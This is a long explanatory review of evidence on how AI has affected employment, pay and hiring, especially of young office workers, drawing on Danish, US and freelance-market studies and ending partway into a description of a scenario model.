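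The 45-fold figure is a poor measure of how much more useful software each engineer produces, because AI can write long code where a person would write short code, and some of it is tests or experiments that nobody keeps. If the value of each engineer's work had risen three- or fourfold, demand would have to grow that much to keep the same number of engineers employed, which is far easier than growing 45-fold. Labour is also most of the cost of writing software, so the break-even elasticity is close to 1.

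US statistics distinguish computer programmers, who mainly write code to someone else's design, from software developers, who work out what to build and how its parts fit together. The Washington Post reported in March 2025 that the number of programmers had fallen by 27.5 percent in two years, while the number of developers had fallen by 0.3 percent. The theories of linked tasks would predict this difference, because writing code was programmers' main task and the one AI does best, while developers kept other tasks that depended on it. But the number of programmers had been falling since the early 2000s, partly because companies moved the work abroad, so AI is at most one cause. Employment has also fallen among the youngest developers, and economists disagree about how much of that is due to AI.

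Job counts also miss changes within a job. Gans gives the example of an engineer who uses AI for documentation, support requests and routine debugging, then spends the time saved refining a tool they enjoy working on. The engineer keeps the same job and salary. Deadlines or pressure from managers can just as easily fill the time saved, in which case AI makes the work more intense but no shorter.

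If AI agents could reliably review each other's code, the main task left to Anthropic's engineers would be deciding what to build. One person can decide enough in a morning to give many agents days of work, so a company would need far fewer engineers unless it found far more software worth building.

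## Has AI reduced employment or pay so far?

Anthropic says it still needs its engineers, but a fast-growing AI company is a poor guide to the wider labour market. By late 2026, researchers in the United States and Denmark had found no clear sign that AI had lowered total employment. They had found that people from occupations exposed to AI were taking longer to find new jobs, perhaps partly because of AI, and that many companies had stopped buying freelance work.

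### Danish workers with and without chatbots

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations at the end of 2023 and again at the end of 2024: accountants, customer support specialists, financial advisers, human resources staff, IT support specialists, journalists, legal professionals, marketing professionals, office clerks, software developers and teachers. About 25,000 people in 7,000 workplaces answered the second survey. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official records that track each person's monthly earnings, hours and occupation, so their results on pay do not depend on what people remembered or believed.

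By late 2024, 43 percent of employers in these occupations encouraged staff to use chatbots and about 6 percent prohibited it. Measured firm characteristics such as size, age and productivity explained only 1.3 percent of the variation in encouragement within an occupation. Similar people in similar jobs therefore often had very different access to AI, which makes them useful to compare.

The comparison takes the change in earnings since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 for people who use chatbots, and subtracts the change for people who don't:

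effect = (change in users' earnings) − (change in non-users' earnings)

A difference-in-differences estimate compares changes in earnings between chatbot users and non-users. It uses changes because the two groups' earnings already differed before ChatGPT. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9 percent more than similar non-users, and other users earned about 4 percent more. AI cannot have caused these gaps, since they were the same before ChatGPT.

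Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that chatbots had close to zero effect on earnings, hours and hourly wages after November 2022, and they can rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day. The study found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations, though the estimates for single occupations are much less precise. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots hired and lost staff at the same rates as others. In the survey, 97.7 percent of users said chatbots had not affected their pay.

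Most chatbot users (85 percent) spent the time they saved on other tasks. About 8 percent of users took on entirely new tasks because of chatbots where employers did nothing to promote them, and about 17 percent did where employers promoted them. Roughly 42 percent of the new AI-related tasks involved producing content, 35 percent checking AI's output or its compliance with rules, and 26 percent fitting AI into the workplace. Some of this work only deals with problems AI created. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot had new work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of it.

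Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation, most clearly into IT support. Users who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. This is weak evidence about AI's effect, because people who move to a better-paid occupation usually see faster earnings growth with or without AI. Comparing them with non-users who also changed occupation would be more informative.

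The 2 percent limit is also less reassuring for workplaces than for individuals. About 18 percent of workers used chatbots daily where employers encouraged it, compared with 7 percent where employers took no initiative. If each additional daily user cut a workplace's need for labour by 18 percent of one person's hours, 11 more daily users per hundred staff would reduce total hours by only 2 percent, about the smallest change the study could detect.

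The survey may also have missed people who had already lost their jobs, since it covered only those working in one of the 11 occupations in mid-2024. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore also tracked everyone who had worked at these workplaces before ChatGPT, including those who later left, and found no difference in their hours.

The Danish study's data end in December 2024, when workers mostly used AI by asking a chatbot questions and agents could not yet complete long tasks on their own. The study is therefore strong evidence that two years of chatbots had little effect on pay and hours, but it doesn't cover the effects of agents since then.

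### American jobs and unemployment

US data cover the period since agents arrived, but they rarely record who uses AI, so researchers mostly compare more and less exposed occupations. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, tracks the mix of occupations. Its researchers explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that if AI were automating jobs at scale, employment should fall in the occupations at greatest risk. Their October 2025 report found no discernible disruption in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025).

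Another year of data did not change that conclusion. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, and that shifts in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival. This analysis would detect a collapse in bookkeeping jobs, but not lower pay or changes in the work of bookkeepers who keep their jobs.

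The evidence on unemployment is less consistent. Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise among highly exposed workers between late 2022 and early 2026. According to SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 for the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points for the least exposed fifth. But a 2026 Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland commentary by Kaymak, *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment had risen more in occupations with greater exposure, especially among young workers.

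Different exposure scores may explain part of the disagreement, since SIEPR uses the older, ability-based index by Felten, Raj and Seamans. Exposed workers normally have lower unemployment, and a weak economy usually hurts them less than it hurts builders or restaurant staff. The nearly equal rise in unemployment that SIEPR finds in both groups could therefore mean that office workers are doing worse than they usually would.

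Kaymak found that workers in exposed occupations were not leaving their jobs any faster, but were taking longer to find new ones. Unemployment can rise substantially this way. If s is the share of employed people who lose or leave a job each month, and f is the share of unemployed people who find one, the unemployment rate settles at

u = s / (s + f)

With a monthly separation rate (s) of 1 percent and a monthly job-finding rate (f) of 25 percent, unemployment is 3.8 percent. If f falls to 20 percent, the average search lengthens from four months to five and unemployment rises to 4.8 percent, even though the rate of job loss has not changed.

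*Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, found a similar pattern (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026). The chance of finding a job fell most for people with stable work histories, and fell more in highly exposed occupations. People in less exposed occupations accounted for about half of the overall decline since mid-2023, according to the companion brief, *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026). AI cannot easily explain that half, so something else must have weakened hiring, and it probably affected exposed workers too.

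Unemployment claims fit a slowdown in hiring better than a wave of dismissals. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, found no statewide surge in claims from occupations exposed to AI between ChatGPT's release and May 2026. Claims did rise among exposed workers who were college-educated, in the San Francisco Bay Area, or in technology industries. By September, average monthly claims from highly exposed occupations statewide had fallen by about 4 percent, to 49,900.

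Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that natural disasters, economic disruptions and seasonal patterns also affect unemployment claims and the unemployment rate. Claims also miss many people, because most unemployed Americans did not apply for benefits in 2022 and graduates looking for a first job usually don't qualify. The Dallas Fed found in January 2026 that employment had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations only among younger workers, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) puts the fall at about 11 percent for those aged 22 to 25.

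One study does find an effect on pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It reports that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 percent lower in occupations where workers used Claude heavily, with no detectable effect on employment. Edlich and Slok estimate the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. A loss of that size suggests that the 6.7 percent is a cut in the level of pay rather than a slight slowdown in its growth.

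The losses were largest for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, at 10.7 percent, and for service workers, at 24.3 percent, while top earners showed no significant effect. A fall of nearly a quarter in two years seems too large for AI alone to explain. Pay in restaurants and other low-wage, in-person work rose unusually fast after the pandemic, so call-centre staff could have fallen behind even without AI.

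### How to count jobs that never existed

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. They attribute the gap to employers not hiring, rather than to layoffs. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, explain that the estimate comes from extending the 2005 to 2019 growth trend to the present, which gives 33.4 million jobs, and subtracting the actual number, 31.9 million.

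White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 jobs since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million. The other 800,000 missing jobs in the estimate come from assuming that the earlier trend would have continued. The estimate also covers a much narrower group than the roughly 100 million people in cognitive occupations.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the trend. The gap of 1.5 million is 4.5 percent of the expected total and opened over about seven years. If white-collar employment had grown about two-thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly than before 2020, for any reason, that would produce the whole gap. Slower growth in the number of graduates, or companies moving work abroad, would affect the figures in the same way as AI. The researchers name higher interest rates and the reversal of heavy hiring during the pandemic as possible causes.

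The timing also makes AI an unlikely cause of the early part of the decline. In April 2023 GPT-4 had been out for one month, and few companies had done more than try it. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a 2026 study by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, who found that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They argue that rising interest rates fit that timing better.

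A rough calculation from AI's limited use also suggests that it explains a minority of the 1.5 million missing jobs. Korinek and colleagues assume that firms used AI for 1.4 percent of all work in mid-2026, equivalent to about 2.2 million of the country's roughly 160 million jobs. To explain the whole gap, AI would have to remove two-thirds of the labour from that work, without lower prices creating any jobs in return. That probably did not happen, since most firms that use AI say they use it only to augment tasks. AI might explain most of the gap if the true share of work were much higher than 1.4 percent.

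### Why comparing occupations and comparing firms give different answers

Comparisons between exposed and unexposed occupations include everyone in an occupation, whether or not their employer uses AI. They can therefore detect jobs lost to AI at firms that never adopted it, but they also include the effects of anything else that happened to the same occupations, such as rising interest rates. Comparing adopters with non-adopters avoids this problem if both groups of firms face the same economic conditions, but it can miss effects that spread from one group to the other.

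Suppose two translation agencies each handle 1,000 orders with 100 translators. One adopts AI, which cuts its labour per order by 40 percent, and lowers its prices. Total orders stay at 2,000. The table shows how many translators each agency needs if the agency with AI takes 800 orders from its rival and if it takes 250.

| | Before | Rival loses 800 orders | Rival loses 250 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
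| Agency with AI | 100 | 108 | 75 |
| Agency without AI | 100 | 20 | 75 |
| Both | 200 | 128 | 150 |

If the rival loses 800 orders, the adopting agency grows by 8 percent while the rival shrinks by 80 percent. Comparing the two would make AI appear to create jobs, even though together they employ 36 percent fewer translators. If the rival loses 250 orders, both agencies shrink by 25 percent, so the comparison shows no effect. Comparing translators with workers in another occupation, such as plumbers, would give the right answer in both cases, provided nothing else had affected translators.

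SIEPR cites a study by economists at Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, in which firms that bought AI services increased their employment by 10 percent in the following two years. The result came mainly from the firms that spent the most on AI per employee. It could mean that AI creates jobs, but it could also occur if those firms took customers from their rivals, or if firms that were already growing bought more software.

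Humlum and Vestergaard argue that adopting firms affect their rivals mainly by changing their own prices, hiring or pay, so finding no change among adopters makes large effects on other firms unlikely. This argument isn't conclusive alone, because the two effects can cancel out, as in the example with 250 orders. Better evidence is that the 11 occupations kept a steady 20 percent share of all hours and earnings in Denmark, which a large loss at firms without AI would have lowered.

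Employers may also respond to AI before they use it. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), from a company that sells workforce data, treats exposure measures as capturing this anticipation and adoption measures as capturing actual use. If every bank froze hiring because its managers expected AI to do the work next year, comparing banks with and without AI would not reveal the freeze. Comparing occupations would reveal it, but could not distinguish it from a freeze caused by high interest rates.

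Comparisons between occupations can also understate losses. Office workers who can't find office jobs may apply for work in shops and restaurants, which makes jobs there harder to get and holds down pay. The gap between exposed and unexposed workers would then narrow because the unexposed workers were worse off too.

### Writing and translation on freelance sites

The evidence that AI replaces workers is clearest among freelancers, because a client can stop ordering work without dismissing anyone or reorganising an office. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) used the payment records of Ramp's business customers to follow firms that had bought work through sites such as Upwork and Fiverr in early 2022. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the share of these firms' spending that went to such sites fell from 0.66 to 0.14 percent, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic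 rose from zero to 2.85 percent. By spring 2025, more than half of the firms were no longer buying freelance work through these sites.

AI was much cheaper than the freelancers. For each dollar they cut from freelance spending, the firms that had relied most on freelancers spent only three cents more on AI. Firms that had relied on them somewhat less spent 30 cents more. These estimates exclude spending on AI from Google and Microsoft, and the pay of any employees who now do the work with AI.

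Part of the drop comes from the choice of firms. Every firm in the sample was buying freelance work in early 2022, so some would have stopped anyway, and firms that started later are excluded. The heaviest buyers had also spent unusually large amounts in late 2021, which suggests some were finishing big projects. Money moved from freelancers could account for less than a fifth of the increase in the AI share, which rose by 2.85 percentage points while the freelance share fell by 0.52.

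Stevens cites research on freelance sites that found demand for writing and translation had fallen by 20 to 50 percent, while demand for machine-learning programming and chatbot development had held steady or risen. This strengthens the case that AI caused the fall, because a weak economy can't easily explain why clients of the same sites cut back on translators but kept hiring programmers to build chatbots. Writing and translation suit AI unusually well because the client sends a complete text or brief and gets back a finished file.

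Freelancers aren't on company payrolls and, in the United States, usually can't claim unemployment benefits, so payroll and claims data miss many of the people for whom the evidence of replacement by AI is strongest. But freelance sites receive well under 1 percent of these firms' spending, so even a collapse in freelance work on those sites would hardly change total employment.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

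Company announcements are the most visible evidence of job losses, but the least reliable. The recruitment firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers attributed 17,375 cuts to AI in the first nine months of 2025, according to Axios, a tiny fraction of the roughly 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals in a typical month. By June 2026 AI had become the most cited reason for announced cuts, according to an Outlook Business article cited by SIEPR.

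Executives have good reasons to blame layoffs on AI. Doing so makes a company look modern, whereas admitting to weak sales or too much hiring during the pandemic makes its managers look bad. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has accused technology companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs, and the investor Marc Andreessen has called AI a "silver bullet excuse". Both men profit from AI and have a motive to play down the jobs it destroys, but economists share some of their doubts. SIEPR adds that some companies cut staff to free up cash for AI investment. AI is a cause of those layoffs even though it doesn't do the work of the people who left.

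Announcements can also understate AI's effect, because a company that shrinks by not replacing people who leave has no layoffs to announce. Klarna's workforce shrank mainly this way. Human resources executives report that AI's effects are more evident in merged roles and unfilled vacancies than in layoffs. This is consistent with Kaymak's finding that people in exposed occupations are taking longer to find new jobs but are not losing jobs faster.

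## Is AI the reason fewer young people are being hired?

When employers hire less, people who don't have a job yet lose the most, so researchers have looked for AI's effects among workers in their early twenties. American payroll records show that since late 2022, the number of young people working in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen, while the number in other occupations has risen. Economists disagree about how much of this change AI has caused.

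### A 19 percent shortfall

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. Their sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. They sort occupations into five groups by Eloundou's exposure ratings and measure how employment in each has changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

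Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). In July 2025 this shortfall was 15 percent.

Only the 11 percent is a loss of jobs, and the rest is growth that didn't happen. The exposed occupations employed 57 percent of the sample's young workers in 2022, so their decline alone would have cut the age group's total employment by about 6 percent. Growth in other occupations offset most of that, and the total fell by 1.9 percent.

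The shortfall may overstate the harm, because some young people who can't find office work take jobs in less exposed occupations and add to the growth there. If half of the missing office workers did so, the less exposed occupations would have grown by less than 3 percent without them, and the shortfall would be 13 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switched between exposure groups, but that measure doesn't count graduates who take their first job in a restaurant.

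Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent. In the figures that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP update monthly, the number of young software developers and customer service staff has fallen while the number of older ones has grown. Age makes little difference among stock clerks, whose work is much less exposed.

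Workers aged 22 to 25 were only 7.4 percent of the sample in 2022, so the fall in their employment barely affects the total. Even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, total employment has grown by about 4 percent. Base pay has hardly diverged, though the records leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

### How slower hiring shrinks the youngest group

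The decline among young workers comes from slower hiring. Since 2022 they have left or lost jobs less often than before, and this rate has fallen at least as much in exposed occupations as in others. In a report for Anthropic that supports this explanation, Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 start jobs in the most exposed occupations has fallen by about 14 percent since 2022. The Intellectualist (2026) gives the same figure in *AI May Reshape the Labor Market by Eliminating Entry-Level Jobs*. The estimate is only just statistically significant, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026) calls the evidence tentative.

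A modest cut in hiring is enough to produce the drop in the payroll data. Suppose a company has 400 employees aged 22 to 25, 100 of each age, all hired at 22. Each year 100 turn 26 and leave the age group, so the company must hire 100 people to keep the group the same size. If it hires 12 percent fewer for three and a half years, the group shrinks by 42 people, or 10.5 percent, without any dismissals or any change in the number of employees in their forties.

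Any cause of slower hiring would show up first among the young, so the age pattern alone is weak evidence that AI is responsible. Many occupations exposed to AI require a degree, so they may also depend more on hiring people in their early twenties. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree, and among workers aged 18 to 21.

Headcounts also can't always distinguish between a hiring freeze, a policy of not replacing people who leave, and dismissals that start with the newest staff, as *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. French contract records described in the same paper show both less hiring and fewer terminations among young workers in highly exposed jobs, much as in the United States.

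Older workers who stay in their jobs may make it even harder for beginners to find work. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that the rates of finding and switching jobs fell more for workers highly exposed to AI than for others. When an experienced analyst doesn't move to another company, their post doesn't open up for someone below them.

### Where people hand the whole task to AI

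The best evidence that AI has contributed to the decline comes from comparing occupations by how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records to measure automating, augmenting and total AI use in each occupation, then compared each measure with the change in employment since 2022. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations with one standard deviation more automating use, which is roughly the typical difference between occupations. The gap was about 4 points for workers aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 40. Augmenting use had no significant link with young workers' employment and a small positive link for workers over 40.

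Interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce this pattern. Moving jobs overseas could produce a similar one, because work that people can hand over whole to Claude is often work that a company can give to a contractor abroad. Bick and colleagues also showed that the software that sorts chats into occupations makes many mistakes.

The decline is also steepest in the states where people use Claude most, reaching about 19 percent for young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Those states tend to have large technology industries, which cut hiring after 2022 for several reasons.

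### Trends that began before ChatGPT

Young workers' employment in exposed occupations was already falling relative to other occupations before ChatGPT was released. This relative employment rose about 13 points early in the pandemic, when office staff could work from home and restaurants closed, and has fallen about 30 points since its mid-2020 peak. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the first 13 points of the fall only reversed the pandemic gain, which was gone by November 2022. The other 17 points took relative employment well below its 2018 and 2019 level, and the gap kept widening after interest rates peaked.

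That answer rules out a simple return to normal, but whatever caused the fall between 2020 and 2022 could have continued afterwards. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* notes that graduates' advantage in employment had been shrinking since the 2010s. Only 3.7 percent of US firms reported using AI in September 2023, though the Census Bureau's question was narrow at the time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept part of this argument. With their broadest set of controls, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab says that other factors probably drove the earlier declines.

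### Interest rates, remote work and education

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Curto Millet link the fall in vacancies to those rises. They also found that vacancies fell as sharply for senior workers as for junior ones, according to The Economist. If AI were mainly replacing beginners, junior vacancies should have fallen more. Vacancies are an imperfect guide to hiring, though, because one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none.

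Remote work is another possible explanation. Beginners learn by sitting near experienced colleagues, so a company whose staff work from home may prefer people who need less teaching. The Harvard economist David Deming told NPR that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT appeared, and that remote work was the more likely cause. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), which includes the interview, also reports a New York Fed analysis in which companies were less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely.

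Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed, then adjusting for other differences between them. The figures are for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms in the data since 2018. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, percentage points | 95 percent range |
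|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the results, partly because the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, are among the least exposed to AI. But the sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it could easily miss how the 2022 rate rises affected software companies that had relied on cheap funding.

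Adjusting for remote work removes only a little of the gap, which also appears in jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. But Lambert and Schindler, using data from online profiles and job postings, found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring weakened once they adjusted for remote work (*Will AI Replace Juniors?*, 2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could on the ADP data and still found a link with AI, so the difference in data probably explains most of the disagreement. The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate in any data, because only two occupations that people can do remotely are in the fifth least exposed to AI. The two may also work together, since firms that took up remote work were later more likely to adopt AI.

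Adjusting for education changes the estimate most, but it is also the hardest adjustment to interpret. Students whose schooling the pandemic disrupted may have left college less well prepared, which would hurt hiring in all jobs that need a degree. In that case, the adjusted figure of about 9 points is the better estimate of how much AI could explain. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn in college, adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect, and 18 points is closer. The adjusted range includes both zero and 18, so these data can't show which estimate is better.

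### Why a national survey shows a smaller gap

The gap is much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment grew 2 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, compared with 13 points less in the ADP data over a similar period. ADP's sample has few very small firms and a disproportionate number of exposed jobs. It also excludes firms founded after the sample began, where some young people may now work.

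The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 points in ADP's records and 21 in the survey. They differ on education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that some of this is due to the Census Bureau's revision of the survey's population weights. So exposed office industries probably employed fewer young people, but the 19 percent figure can't be assumed to hold for the whole country.

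The study's earlier headline figures have also proved fragile. The 2025 versions reported declines of 13 and then 16 percent after adjusting for changes that affected a whole firm. When the researchers improved how they match job titles to occupations, these adjusted estimates changed more than the raw figures did. The 2026 version therefore leads with the raw comparison, which depends on fewer choices but rules out fewer other explanations.

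### Why graduate unemployment has not jumped

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a rise in unemployment in the summer of 2026, when new graduates entered a labour market with far more AI in use than before. They used the government's monthly household survey and counted people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who were no longer studying. They compared June, July and August with the same months of earlier years, because graduates' unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year.

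The unemployment rate for recent college graduates was 7.3 percent in summer 2026, compared with 6.3 percent in 2022 and 7.8 percent in 2024, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). It had not risen significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. When Fairlie and Wu included people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one, the rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it still did not increase significantly in 2026. They found some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations that people can do remotely.

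The rate was higher in 2024 than in 2026, so the rise came before AI agents could do long tasks. That timing fits a general hiring slump better than AI. But a survey of this kind can miss a moderate effect. If it covered 2,000 graduates in the labour force, for example, the margin of error on a 7 percent rate would be about plus or minus 1.1 points.

Employment in exposed jobs can fall by 11 percent while unemployment hardly changes. In the invented example below, a group of 1,000 graduates loses 58 exposed jobs. Of those 58 people, 40 take other work, 12 go to graduate school and 6 stay unemployed.

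| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| In exposed jobs | 530 | 472 |
| In other jobs | 400 | 440 |
| Unemployed | 70 | 76 |
| In graduate school | 0 | 12 |
| Unemployment rate | 7.0% | 7.7% |

If all 58 had kept looking without success, the rate would be 12.8 percent. In this example, the loss is mostly in pay and in the kind of work graduates do.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares college subjects by their exposure to AI. It finds that for new graduates in the most exposed subjects, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. If those subjects accounted for a fifth of graduates, and everyone without a job counted as unemployed, the overall graduate unemployment rate would rise by only 1 percentage point. Fairlie and Wu's rate moved by more than that between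 2022 and 2024, so a national average could easily hide the effect. The number of graduates in subjects such as computer science was also growing rapidly before ChatGPT, which would make jobs harder to find even without AI.

The studies also cover different groups of workers. ADP's figures include young workers without degrees, among whom the link with AI exposure is clearer. In occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers are graduates, the most exposed jobs declined while the least exposed grew, and the gap extended to workers aged up to 30. In occupations where most workers are graduates, young people's employment fell at nearly every level of exposure.

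The findings in *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington research group, fit this pattern. The four broad groups of occupations that have grown most since 2023 employ 85 percent of young graduates, while the groups that shrank were more likely to employ young people without degrees. Figures for such broad groups can hide a fall in junior programming jobs, but they make a general fall in jobs for young graduates unlikely.

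### Codified and tacit knowledge

AI might replace beginners and help their seniors because the two groups have different kinds of knowledge. Codified knowledge is what people can write down and teach, such as accounting rules or the syntax of a programming language. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, such as sensing that a client is about to leave. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge, and language models can learn much of that from text.

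Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured an occupation's codified knowledge mainly by the formal education it requires, and its tacit knowledge mainly by the experience and on-the-job training it requires. Young workers' employment grew more slowly where codified knowledge mattered more, and experienced workers' employment grew faster where tacit knowledge mattered more. The link for young workers is no longer significant after adjusting for the share of graduates, so the evidence that AI replaces codified knowledge is weak. The link for experienced workers holds after the adjustment, but it could also arise if firms preferred experienced staff in uncertain times.

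The division is also less sharp than it sounds, because language models learn unwritten rules too. They are more likely to lack knowledge that does not appear in any document, such as why a client left their previous firm.

Managers' stated preferences fit the idea that beginners are easiest to replace with AI on simple work. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, managers rated on a five-point scale how willing they would be to use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee. Their willingness was 0.54 points lower for more complex tasks.

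### Who would train the next senior workers?

Beginners gain tacit knowledge by doing the routine work that AI now does well. A junior accountant who reconciles hundreds of accounts learns to spot an odd one, and the firm gets useful work in return. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes entry-level jobs as the place where employers also judge new staff and find people to promote.

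Suppose a junior costs a firm $80,000 a year in pay and supervision and does routine work worth $70,000. Three years of training then cost the firm $30,000. If the trained employee stays for two more years and brings in $40,000 a year more than they cost, the firm gains $80,000, which more than covers the training. When AI can do the routine work for almost nothing, the junior's contribution might fall to $30,000 a year. Training then costs $150,000, and the firm is better off hiring someone a competitor has trained. If every firm does this, there will eventually be too few experienced people to hire.

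AI could also make training cheaper. In the trial with customer support staff, the least experienced workers gained most from AI's advice, which suggests that a good system can pass on some of what experts know. If AI halved the training period in this example, training would cost $75,000 and just pay for itself. Juniors could also accept lower pay while they learn, as apprentices once did, though graduates with student loans may not be able to afford it.

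A shortage of experienced workers would take years to appear. If the number of young workers in exposed jobs fell by 11 percent and none of the missing workers entered later, those jobs would have at most about 11 percent fewer people with ten years' experience in the mid-2030s. That would matter less if AI could do senior work by then. It would matter most if AI took over routine work but experienced people were still needed to catch its mistakes, because fewer people would have the experience to do so.

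### Data that could separate the explanations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that the ideal data would cover all employment at frequent intervals, with each worker's age and occupation. That would show whether young people missing from ADP's firms have found similar jobs elsewhere, but not why firms hire fewer of them. To find out why, researchers would also need to know when each firm adopted AI and for which tasks, which ADP's anonymised records don't show. In Denmark, where records link workers to their employers' use of AI, firms that adopted AI did not drive the fall in junior jobs, but this finding covers only the period up to the end of 2024.

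With such data, the explanations would predict different things.

| Explanation | What the data would show |
|---|---|
| AI | Junior hiring falls after a firm automates the tasks juniors did, and falls more than at similar firms that did not |
| Interest rates | Hiring falls most at firms that depend on outside funding, for senior staff too, and recovers as rates come down |
| Remote work | Junior hiring recovers at firms that bring staff back to the office, whether or not they use AI |
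| Weaker schooling | Employers hire young people as often as before when their test scores match those of earlier graduates |

Some firms may stop hiring before they adopt AI, so researchers would also have to ask managers why they left posts unfilled. Much of the basic information already exists because American employers report nearly every employee's pay to state unemployment insurance offices each quarter. But few states ask for the employee's occupation.

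## How would the labour market adjust if AI displaced office workers quickly?

The fall in junior hiring has been gradual, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if AI displaced millions of office workers within a few years. Economists have to rely on models and what happened to people who lost their jobs for other reasons. Korinek and colleagues built their model to study such rapid change. It follows the US economy month by month to the start of 2030 under three scenarios, which they call modest, substantial and extreme. They do not say how likely each is.

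The paper comes from the institute of Anthropic, a company that sells AI. Forecasts of large effects make its products look valuable, but forecasts of mass unemployment make regulation more likely. The equations are mostly standard in academic economics, so the company's interests could matter most in the choice of inputs. Anyone can change the main inputs in an online version, *What will our economic future look like?* Eighteen economists, including Acemoglu and Autor, commented on a draft, though Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions.

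### What goes into the model

Six inputs account for most of the difference between the scenarios. The share of work that AI affects, m, includes every task AI can speed up or take over, weighted by what employers pay for it. Diffusion, d, is the share of that work for which firms actually use AI. The gain, a, measures on a logarithmic scale how much cheaper each piece of work becomes. A gain of 0.45 means that the same money buys 57 percent more work, because e^0.45 ≈ 1.57.

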